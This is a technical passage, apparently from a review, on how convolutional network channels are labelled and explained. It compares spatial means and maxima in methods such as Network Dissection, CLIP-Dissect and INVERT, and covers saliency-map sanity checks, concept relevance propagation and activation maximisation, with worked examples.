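where p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that t describes all the images in B, and p(t) is the average of this probability over the layer's channels. The second term keeps a vague word such as "picture" from winning for every channel.

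The means therefore affect the label only by determining which images rank highest and in what order. Oikarinen and Weng note that any function that turns a map into one number could replace the mean. They say the method's main limitation is that it doesn't use spatial information. In return, the method is fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while an older method that compares regions took more than four hours.

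### Matching regions to words

That older method comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most of these labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

For each channel, Network Dissection finds the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the channel's responses exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold. It then measures how much this region overlaps with each concept's region, dividing the total number of pixels in both regions across all images by the total number in either. It labels the channel with the concept that has the largest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

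Suppose a channel responds to car wheels, which are small in most street scenes. One photograph is divided into a 4 by 4 grid, where a wheel fills one cell and the road fills six. The channel responds strongly in the wheel's cell and also in a road cell beside it, because receptive fields overlap. The label "street" describes the whole scene, so it covers all 16 cells.

| Concept | Cells covered | Cells shared with the response | Cells in either | Overlap |
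| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Road | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| Street | 16 | 2 | 16 | 0.13 |

Network Dissection would label the channel "wheel". In CLIP-Dissect, the same feature map only ranks the photograph high among the channel's images. If the other top images also show streets, CLIP may score "street" above "wheel", because it scores each picture as a whole and the wheels are small.

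The difference is a covariance, as it was for gradients and CAV weights. Let M(p) be 1 where the response exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and let L(p) be 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. The number of shared cells is N times the product of their means, plus N times their covariance. The two terms are 0.125 and 0.875 for the wheel, 0.75 and 0.25 for the road, and 2 and 0 for the street. Ranking the concepts by the means alone therefore puts the street first and the wheel last.

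Network Dissection still ignores much of the spatial arrangement, because it uses where a response falls relative to a labelled region but not where it falls in the image. When Bau and colleagues merged the labels of their source datasets, they dropped words such as "left" and "top", so a "left front cat leg" became a "cat" and a "leg". Their method can therefore separate a wheel from a road but cannot label a channel "left wheel".

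The fixed threshold also penalizes concepts that cover large areas. A channel counts as active at only 0.5 percent of all positions. If a concept covers 10 percent of them, the overlap cannot exceed about 0.5/10 = 0.05, even if every active position lies on the concept.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per channel of an AlexNet, with the most active regions highlighted. They counted only channels that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Broden has too few low-level concepts to describe many of the first layer's channels, so the lower figure for automatic labels does not mean that overlap works badly there.

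### Separating concepts by the choice of images

Labeling image regions takes a lot of work. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that needs only a list of what each image contains. INVERT normally averages each feature map and then computes an AUC for each concept, which is the probability that a random image with the concept has a higher mean than a random image without it. It can also combine concepts, as in "dog OR llama".

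Suppose that the wheel channel has these means on four photographs:

| Photograph | Wheel | Street | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy street | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| Street with one car | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | no | no | 0.1 |
| Beach | no | no | 0.0 |

"Wheel" and "street" both have an AUC of 1, so the means cannot distinguish between the two labels. Adding an image of an empty street with a mean of 0.05 leaves the AUC for "wheel" at 1 but lowers the AUC for "street" to 5/6, or 0.83. A mean can therefore support the right label if the probe set includes images where the wheel and the street appear separately.

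Bykov and colleagues did something similar with a channel at the end of ResNet-18. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, INVERT labelled the channel "African chameleon". The team then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, laid over randomly chosen photographs. INVERT then labelled it "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The mean was enough to identify the watermark because the photographs beneath it varied. However, the team knew to add watermarks only because earlier research had shown that ImageNet networks respond to them.

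### Do the tests average too?

Labels are easiest to check for a classifier's outputs, because each output has a known class. CLIP-Dissect labeled 95 percent of ResNet-50's outputs correctly when the candidate labels were the ImageNet classes. But an output is already one number per image, so this result does not test whether averaging a feature map is harmless.

The same problem affects the comparison between INVERT and Network Dissection. INVERT named 73.2 percent of ResNet-18's outputs correctly and Network Dissection 19.2 percent, but these outputs have no map for Network Dissection to compare with a region. The methods were much closer on two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps. INVERT scored 98.8 percent against 95.1 percent on one, and both scored 95.2 percent on the other. Bykov and colleagues summarized each of these maps by its maximum, so the results don't support using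 the mean either.

Hidden channels have no known answer. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a label by giving it to an image generator and checking whether the channel responds more strongly to the generated images than to a control set of photographs. They average each feature map and compare the two sets of means in two ways. One is the AUC, and the other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

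MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) / (standard deviation on control images).

For ResNet-50, the average AUC was 0.96 for INVERT's labels and 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's. Labels from MILAN, which trains a captioning network on descriptions of active image regions, averaged 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. INVERT also averages the maps, as the test does. Three of the six networks in this comparison were ResNets tested just after global average pooling, which leaves no spatial arrangement for any method to use.

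The standard prompt is for a close-up of the concept, so even a wheel fills most of the frame and the mean activation mostly reflects the wheel. But generated streets are likely to contain cars, so "street" could also score well for the wheel channel, and both labels would then pass the test.

Scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18. Averaging may be part of the reason, but low-level patterns are also hard to describe in words, and an image generator may produce poor images from a phrase such as "white objects".

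### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the measures themselves, using channels and other units with a known or well-fitting concept. One test randomly deletes half of the concept's labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The other adds labels to random inputs, doubling the number labelled, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units for which each measure did.

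| Measure | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of top images that fit the label | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| AUC, as in INVERT and CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Overlap | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The first row describes the usual human test, in which people see a channel's top images and judge whether the label fits. If the wheel channel's top images all show streets, "street" and "outdoors" both pass. In CLIP-Dissect's test, people rated how well labels fit the ten top images, giving its labels an average of 3.57 out of 5 and random labels 2.61. Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the ranking, at images sampled from the top 1 and 5 percent, and found that many were only loosely related to the label. Labels for colours and other low-level concepts fit these images better.

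Overlap passes both checks, but one can also compute it from whole images by counting each image as active or inactive, so this result is not evidence for comparing regions. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the measure and the level of detail as separate choices and tested only the measure. Among the vision evaluations in their survey of earlier work, only Network Dissection and two studies that extended it scored individual pixels, while the rest scored whole images.

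Later methods mostly continue this practice. *DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) adapts CLIP-Dissect to networks whose channels compete, and keeps the spatial mean for convolutional layers. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) reduces each map to one number, and a language model proposes labels over ten rounds. An image generator makes five pictures for each proposed label, and the label's score is the channel's average response to them. For one channel, the proposed label changed from "pool table" in an early round to "weightlifting" later.

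LINE's average AUC on the CoSy test was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. Because LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, Zaigrajew and colleagues also computed the correlation between each channel's activations on real images and a vision-language model's scores for its label. LINE again scored highest, but its average correlation was only 0.047, so the labels accounted for very little of the variation in the activations. This test also uses one number per channel for each image.

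One of LINE's rivals, Describe-and-Dissect, keeps some spatial information by cropping images to their most active regions and describing the crops. Its average AUC on the CoSy test was only 0.76, and Zaigrajew and colleagues question whether cropping is viable, since crops can be hard to recognise. But the evidence against cropping is mixed, because Describe-and-Dissect's average correlation was 0.041, second only to LINE's, and it came first on both networks trained to recognise scenes.

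Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. In two examples, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the channel's activation almost to zero. Even with averaged maps, this test could show whether the channel in the wheel example responds to the wheels or the street, because the street would remain after the wheels were removed. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the label was wrong.

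### Would the maximum give better labels?

There seems to be no published direct comparison of labels made from means and labels made from maxima. Oikarinen and Weng used the maximum for one figure, to match an earlier collection of human descriptions, but did not report how this changed the labels.

The figure shows that the maximum has some of the same problems. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, a channel that probably detects stripes was labeled "zebra", and one that seems to detect blue was labeled "underwater". A third channel responded to white backgrounds, but its label didn't reflect this. The maximum can capture a small, strong response, but CLIP scores the whole picture, so the label can describe the surrounding scene.

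The choice between mean and maximum should matter more when a channel has both strong local responses and weak widespread ones. Suppose the wheel channel responds to a parked car with 8 in two of 16 cells and 0 in the rest, and to an empty cobbled square with 1.5 in every cell. The square ranks higher by mean (1.5 to 1), but the car ranks higher by maximum (8 to 1.5). With enough such pictures in the probe set, using the mean could lead to the label "cobblestones" and using the maximum to "car". This fits the concept-whitening experiment, in which the mean was the worst of four summaries for detecting whole objects in a late layer.

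### Class selectivity

Researchers also use averages to measure how strongly a channel favours one class, without giving it a label. *Selectivity considered harmful*, a paper from 2020, explains the calculation, which it takes from earlier work by Morcos and colleagues. For each image, one takes the spatial mean of the feature map after the nonlinearity, then averages these means over all images of each class. If μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average for the other classes, the selectivity index is

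SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A channel's class selectivity index, computed from its mean activations, is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that a channel with some information about many classes can have a low index. Because the activations are averaged over space, the index also misses differences in where the channel responds. If a channel responds on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, with equal means, its index for these two classes is 0, although its maps distinguish them perfectly.

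The index can also understate a strong local response. Suppose a channel on a 7 by 7 grid responds with 0.5 in every cell for all classes, except that one cell rises to 25 for bicycles. The mean is 1 for bicycles and 0.5 for the rest, so the index is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If we used the maximum of each map instead of the mean, the index would be 24.5/25.5, or 0.96.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) removed feature maps from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. This is good evidence that a high selectivity index does not make a channel important. But the index is computed from activations averaged over positions, so some channels with a low index may still have distinguished classes through the layout of their responses. The experiment therefore does not show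 that networks rely equally on channels with and without information about class. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which follows the index through the training of ResNet-50, also averages over positions.

### When the mean is the better description

A texture or scene that fills the frame has no separate region to find. Broden applies texture and scene labels to whole images, so L(p) is 1 everywhere and its covariance with the response is zero. The number of shared cells is then N times the mean of M. For these concepts, Network Dissection therefore uses an average, though of the thresholded map rather than the original responses. The mean of the original responses may be the better summary because it also counts weak responses spread over the image, whereas the maximum depends on a single cell.

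The mean is also the right quantity to describe when the network itself averages at that layer. Oikarinen and Weng compared their CLIP-Dissect labels with those of two other methods at such a layer in ResNet-50. For each photograph, they found the channel that contributed most to the predicted class, meaning the one with the largest product of mean and head weight. They then guessed the photograph's class by choosing the class name closest in meaning to that channel's label. The guess was right for 10.3 percent of photographs with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4 percent with Network Dissection's and 2.3 percent with MILAN's. CLIP-Dissect's larger vocabulary may explain much of its lead over Network Dissection, since Broden, the source of Network Dissection's labels, lacks the ImageNet class names.

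A label for a channel's mean activation may not show where in the image the evidence was. In Bykov and colleagues' ResNet-18, the "Chinese text" channel has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", and another channel with a large weight detects boxes. For a photograph of a carton with a watermark, Grad-CAM highlighted the watermark for the "Chinese text" channel and the box for the other. The labels came from averaged maps, but locating the watermark and the box required the maps before averaging.

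## Do pixel-level saliency maps keep what averaging loses?

A channel's label names a feature without locating it in the photograph. Pixel-level saliency maps score every pixel of one image by its effect on one prediction, but they don't name the feature at that pixel. Grad-CAM stops at a coarse grid of feature-map cells, whereas these maps trace the prediction back to the input, so they might seem to restore everything that a channel's mean leaves out.

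### Scoring each pixel

The simplest score is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to a CNN trained on ImageNet. If S is the logit of a class and x_i the value of pixel i, the gradient is

∂S/∂x_i.

Their map shows its absolute value, or for a colour image the largest absolute value among the three colours. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the score a lot. The map doesn't show whether the pixel counts for or against the class.

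Gradient times input, x_i · ∂S/∂x_i, is the HiResCAM product applied to pixels, and it is likewise exact when the score is linear.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which Visual-TCAV applies to feature maps, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For pixels, the path runs straight from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the actual image x:

(x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

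The result is the pixel's share of the difference between the two images' scores, and the shares of all pixels add up to that difference.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. A large drop means the prediction depended on something under the square.

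The score S = 2A − B + u(C), computed from three pixels A, B and C, shows how these methods differ. Here u(C) rises with C until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The baseline is zero for every pixel, and occlusion replaces one pixel at a time with zero.

| Pixel | Value | Part of the score | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Drop when occluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
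| A | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Pixel C lies in the kind of flat region that HiResCAM handled poorly, so the gradient and gradient times input both assign it zero. Integrated gradients and occlusion detect its contribution because they compare the image with one in which C is absent.

Those two methods agree here only because the pixels act separately. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the score is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole score of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input a half. Occlusion would give each input 1, because removing either one reduces the score to 0. When pixels affect the score only in combination, the attribution each one receives depends partly on how the method divides credit.

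Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. If unit k has relevance R_k and receives a_i w_ik from unit i, its basic rule passes back

R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk.

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives 4 from one input and −1 from another, the inputs get 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. At the pixels, positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues point out that a map can add up to the score without being sensible. For example, dividing the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would also preserve the total, but evidence against the class would look like support.

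### Location that a mean lacks

All these maps can distinguish a cat on the left from a cat on the right, even when the network ends in global average pooling, because each pixel's route through the earlier layers depends on what surrounds it. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network only on image labels, then used its gradient maps to draw boxes around objects. Their top-five localisation error in the 2013 ImageNet competition was 46.4 percent. They had to extend the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour because the map might cover only an object's most distinctive part.

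Occlusion can even locate what a channel's mean depends on. For three photographs, Zeiler and Fergus took the channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer and recorded its total activation for each position of the square. Like the mean, this total contains no location, but its changes as the square moves show which parts of the photograph affect it. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's total and the probability of the right breed. In a photograph of a car, the channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third photograph, the channel responded to people's faces, while the prediction depended on a dog. The most active channel is therefore not always the one that matters most to the prediction, though three examples are too few to show how often this happens.

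The square can also add evidence that was not in the original image, as the mask over the garden spider did. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the square's colour affected how important the covered features appeared. Their software can therefore fill the square with random pixels, which are less likely than a plain patch to introduce new edges.

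### What adding up the channels hides

To reach a pixel, a gradient has to pass through every channel of the layers in between. With g_c(p) again standing for the gradient at channel c and position p of one such layer, the chain rule gives

∂S/∂x_i = Σ_p Σ_c g_c(p) · ∂f_c(p)/∂x_i.

Each pixel's value is a sum over channels. If one channel contributes 3 through a pixel and another contributes −3, the pixel is blank although both channels affected the score. If both contribute 3, the pixel is bright, but the map doesn't show that there were two features or what they were. Layer-wise relevance propagation also sums the relevance from different channels, and occlusion removes every feature under the occluding square at once.

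Combining a pixel's three colour values into one raises a similar problem. In *SpecXAI*, Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023) split the local behaviour of AlexNet and VGG into components and drew each as a heatmap in two ways. When they multiplied the weights by the input and summed over the channels, positive and negative parts cancelled over much of the background. When they averaged the weights alone over the channels, the background looked much more important.

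A saliency map and a list of channel totals therefore leave out different information. Suppose two photographs are each divided into a left cell and a right cell, and each cell contributes to a score. One photograph has a red wall on the left and a white ball on the right, and the other has them reversed.

| Photograph | Red, left | Red, right | Round, left | Round, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
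| Wall left, ball right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ball left, wall right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In both photographs, adding over positions gives 2 for red and 2 for round, and adding over channels gives 2 for the left cell and 2 for the right cell. Even with both sets of totals, you couldn't tell which feature was on which side. For the last grid of ResNet-50, the two sets together contain 2,048 + 49 = 2,097 numbers, whereas the full table of contributions has 100,352. So a saliency map recovers the positions that averaging removed, but loses the separation between channels.

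Looking at the highlighted part of the photograph helps only partly, because a region such as the zebra's flank contains several features that could have been the evidence. A saliency map also explains the network's output for only one image, so it can't show whether the network generally recognises a breed by the dog's face. Simonyan and colleagues used a separate method to visualise what their network had learned about a class as a whole.

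### Replacing the network's weights

A saliency map that falls neatly on the object may still depend little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the model randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the last layer back to the first and one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In the data randomisation test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method that explains what a network has learned should give clearly different maps in both tests.

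The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which also discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too.

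Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. Measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as the failing methods' maps did.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the pixel scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible through several more stages. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image is visible in the map even when the gradients are noise. The effect is especially strong on handwritten digits, because a black background pixel has a value of zero and always gets a score of zero.

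Adebayo and colleagues also show why a map can outline an object without any learning. In their example, one 3 by 3 filter is applied to a grey image, negative responses are set to zero and the rest are added up, which is average pooling up to a constant factor. Each pixel affects nine responses, each through a different filter weight, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights for the positive responses. In a plain area, the nine responses are usually all positive or all zero, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, only some are positive, so the gradient differs. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter's weights are random.

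### Doubts about the tests

The mixed verdict on integrated gradients came out of a dispute. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, had reported that random networks produce maps similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the designers of integrated gradients, replied that the comparison had ignored signs and included pixels that were bound to be zero. These are the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical digit image. Shared zeros can make unrelated maps look similar, since two random lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their places.

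When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation for integrated gradients fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining correlation came from the image. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero. Adebayo and colleagues therefore report results both with and without signs in their later paper. Sundararajan and Taly's criticism of the correlations is convincing, but a saliency map that ignores signs can still mislead people who look at it.

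Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in such rankings. Their main point is that noise does well. One factor in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. A method that painted random dots would thus get an almost perfect score, and gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise.

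Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the last layers are randomised. If the earlier layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can, so the map should leave that patch blank. When they randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, relevance maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and not the grass. In ResNets, shortcuts carry signals around each block of layers, so randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left many logits close to their old values.

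In a test that replaced parts of the image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation predicted the drop in the network's output much better than plain gradients did. The methods ranked in nearly the opposite order in the randomisation tests. Blurring creates unusual images, so the blurring test doesn't settle which ranking is right.

Guided backpropagation's maps change little even when the whole network is randomized, so intact early layers can't explain the failure. The choice of images might, because a map has fewer ways to be wrong when a photograph contains only one object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two items, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. A good map has to highlight that item and leave out the other, and a random network has no information about which is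 which. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on these pictures.

Failing the test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. Researchers don't always interpret the tests this way. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, presents both randomisation tests as a way to detect maps that don't depend on the model or its training data. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised its own model's weights and found little similarity between the old and new maps. It concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although noise would also have passed the test.

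Other tests are also inconclusive. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the heatmaps that scored best on overlap differed from those that scored best on insertion, so no single measure can replace the others.

### One map per channel

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keeps the channels apart. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and continues to the pixels. The result is a map for that channel and that class. If all the relevance passes through the chosen layer, the maps for its channels add up to the ordinary relevance map:

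R_i = Σ_k R_i(k),

where R_i(k) is the value at pixel i in the map for channel k. Adding up a channel's map over all pixels gives its total contribution to the prediction. The method therefore supplies the separate entries that were missing for the red wall and the white ball, as well as both sets of totals.

For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map was hottest on the head. The separate maps showed "red spot" and "black eyes" channels on the head and two "dots" channels on the body. Dotted texture contributed most overall, so, as in the earlier class activation map of a bird, the hottest area need not contribute the most in total.

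Channels can also respond in the same place but have opposite effects. In a VGG-16, several channels responded to the buttons in photographs of remote controls and laptops. Two channels for round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the reverse. In an ordinary saliency map, these effects would partly cancel over the same buttons.

The method makes the same assumptions as relevance propagation, including its rule for dividing relevance. If a later unit responds only when the channels for red and round are both active, the two channels split its relevance, although removing either would remove the whole response. The method also relies on single channels having a recognisable meaning. A layer can have hundreds of channels, so people see only the few with the highest total relevance.

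### Choosing example images by relevance

A channel's map shows where it mattered, but people still need to find out what it detects. The usual way is to look at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead rank images by the channel's relevance to a prediction, which they call relevance maximisation. They define two versions, one that adds up the relevance over all positions in the channel's feature map and one that takes the maximum:

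T_sum = Σ_p R_k(p) and T_max = max_p R_k(p).

Here R_k(p) is the relevance of channel k at position p. Most of the paper's figures use the sum. For maps of a fixed size, the sum ranks images in the same order as the spatial mean, so even a method designed to preserve location usually discards it when choosing examples. The method can show location again when it displays the images, by cropping each one to the relevant area and blacking out the rest.

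Averaging a channel's activation can highlight different images from averaging its relevance. For one VGG-16 channel, the images with the highest total activation showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, while those with the highest total relevance showed alligators and limousines, often grey. The channel accounted for 0.8 percent of the layer's total absolute relevance in the top image by activation, an ambulance, compared with 5.1 percent in the top image by relevance, an alligator. A high mean activation can therefore come from an image in which the network barely uses the channel.

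Achtibat and colleagues also compared selecting images by the sum of a channel's activations with selecting them by the maximum. For a channel that was most relevant to maritime classes such as coral reefs and sharks, selecting by the sum gave maritime scenes, but selecting by the maximum gave mostly dogs' legs with long fur. For a channel that detected bow ties and neckties, the maximum gave ties and the sum gave round, orange things. As in the earlier comparisons of means and maxima, neither summary suited both the widespread feature and the small one.

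When images were ranked by relevance instead of activation, both versions found the expected images for both channels, and the two sets of images overlapped more across the network. Relevance is therefore less sensitive to the choice of summary. But this agreement doesn't prove that the images describe the channel correctly, since both rankings could be misleading.

### Can people use the maps?

Achtibat and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. They showed online workers explanations of predictions for images with a border and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 workers evaluated each of five explanation methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the methods, where guessing would give 50.

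| Method | Border mattered | Border did not matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept relevance propagation with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, also did worse than concept relevance propagation. People using integrated gradients did little better than chance, even though a border has a fixed place, which should have favoured maps that show only location.

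The study doesn't establish that separating the channels made the difference, because only the group that did best also saw example images. A group with ordinary heatmaps and example images would have helped separate the two effects. The study also covers only one artefact and people without special training. Even participants using the best method wrongly blamed the border in 27 percent of the cases where it had no effect. They also gave its explanations the lowest clarity rating of the five methods, while participants using integrated gradients were the most confident in their answers, at about 77 percent.

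## Does activation maximisation keep spatial structure?

Unlike a saliency map, activation maximisation is meant to show what a channel responds to in general. The usual procedure maximises the channel's spatial mean, although the synthetic images it produces have eyes, fur and curves in definite places.

### Climbing the gradient

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009 for networks other than CNNs. As Grün and colleagues recount, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman adapted it to image classifiers in 2013. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem as

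x* = arg max_x a(x),

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for image x, and x* is the image with the highest activation. The network's weights stay fixed while the computer changes the image. It starts from random noise, calculates the gradient of a with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises a, and repeats. A gradient saliency map uses the same kind of gradient, but only once and on a real photograph.

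On its own, this gives poor results. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show that the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. They suspect that strides and pooling are partly responsible, because these leave checkerboards in the gradient. Researchers therefore constrain the image in one of three ways:

- They penalise fine detail, for instance by blurring the image at each step. This also discourages genuine edges.
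- They shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing.
- They search only among images that a generative model can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which details came from the network and which from the generator.

Olah and colleagues used random transformations over 2,560 steps, and adjusted colours and spatial frequencies so that fine detail no longer dominated the gradient.

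Such constraints lower the activation. In a tutorial for Lucid, the software that accompanies their article, one channel's objective reached 2,420 after 512 steps without transformations and 1,196 with strong ones. Part of the drop may come from measuring the response on transformed images. Even so, the recognisable image is a compromise between activating the channel and being interpretable to people, so it is not the true maximum.

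### One position or the whole map

Let f_c(p; x) be the response of channel c at position p to image x. Olah and colleagues distinguish two objectives for studying a single feature. The neuron objective maximises the response at one position,

f_c(p; x),

and the channel objective covers the whole feature map. They used the channel objective for most of their images. Their article writes it as a selection of every position in the channel, without specifying how to combine the responses. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, who used Lucid, describe its channel objective as maximising the spatial mean,

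m_c(x) = (1/N) Σ_p f_c(p; x).

Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation for a PyTorch adaptation of Lucid, gives the same definition and makes this objective the default.

The gradient of the mean at pixel i is

∂m_c/∂x_i = (1/N) Σ_p ∂f_c(p; x)/∂x_i.

Every position therefore pushes the pixels in its receptive field towards the pattern that activates the channel most strongly. The filters are the same everywhere, so the pattern should appear repeatedly across the image. With the neuron objective, only one receptive field matters, so the pattern should appear once. Lucent's documentation describes the same contrast.

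Structure inside a receptive field can survive in both cases. If a channel responds to a wheel with spokes inside a rim, the synthetic image can show that arrangement. In late layers, where receptive fields cover much of the image, the pattern can be a whole object.

Neither objective shows where the feature occurs in photographs. The channel objective spreads it over the frame, and the neuron objective puts it at the position p that the researcher chose, which in Lucent is the centre by default. A picture filled with wheels doesn't show that wheels usually touch a road, or that the channel responded to one small wheel in a corner of a street scene.

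A channel that responds only near one border could be an exception, because raising its mean would require putting the pattern near that border. But Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels to avoid edge artefacts and shifted it by up to 16 pixels, which would weaken this effect.

Researchers can study how two channels interact by maximising the sum of their objectives, m_A + m_B. This sum is the same whether the two patterns lie in the same place or in different places, just as the channel means are the same for the tomato and for the red wall and white ball. In the Lucid tutorial, one channel reached 1,151 on its own and another reached 1,785, but a single image optimised for both reached a sum of only 2,312, presumably because the patterns competed for space.

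Two compatible patterns can merge. Olah and colleagues added a channel for black and white to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. The objective rewards both patterns at every position, so merging them raises both means at once. The result shows that the two features can coexist in an image, but not that they do in the photographs the network was trained on.

### The arrangement inside the last filter

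The channel objective can even ignore part of the arrangement that the channel detects. Lucid's tutorial maximises responses before the ReLU, as Borowski and colleagues did, because if the starting noise gives a channel only negative responses, its gradient after the ReLU is zero and the search cannot begin.

Apart from stride and border effects, however, a channel's mean before the ReLU depends only on the means of its input channels and the filter's total weight for each one. The spatial arrangement of the filter's weights therefore doesn't affect the objective.

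Suppose a column of four cells has one channel for eyes and one for mouths. A filter adds the eye response in a cell to the mouth response in the cell below and subtracts 1.

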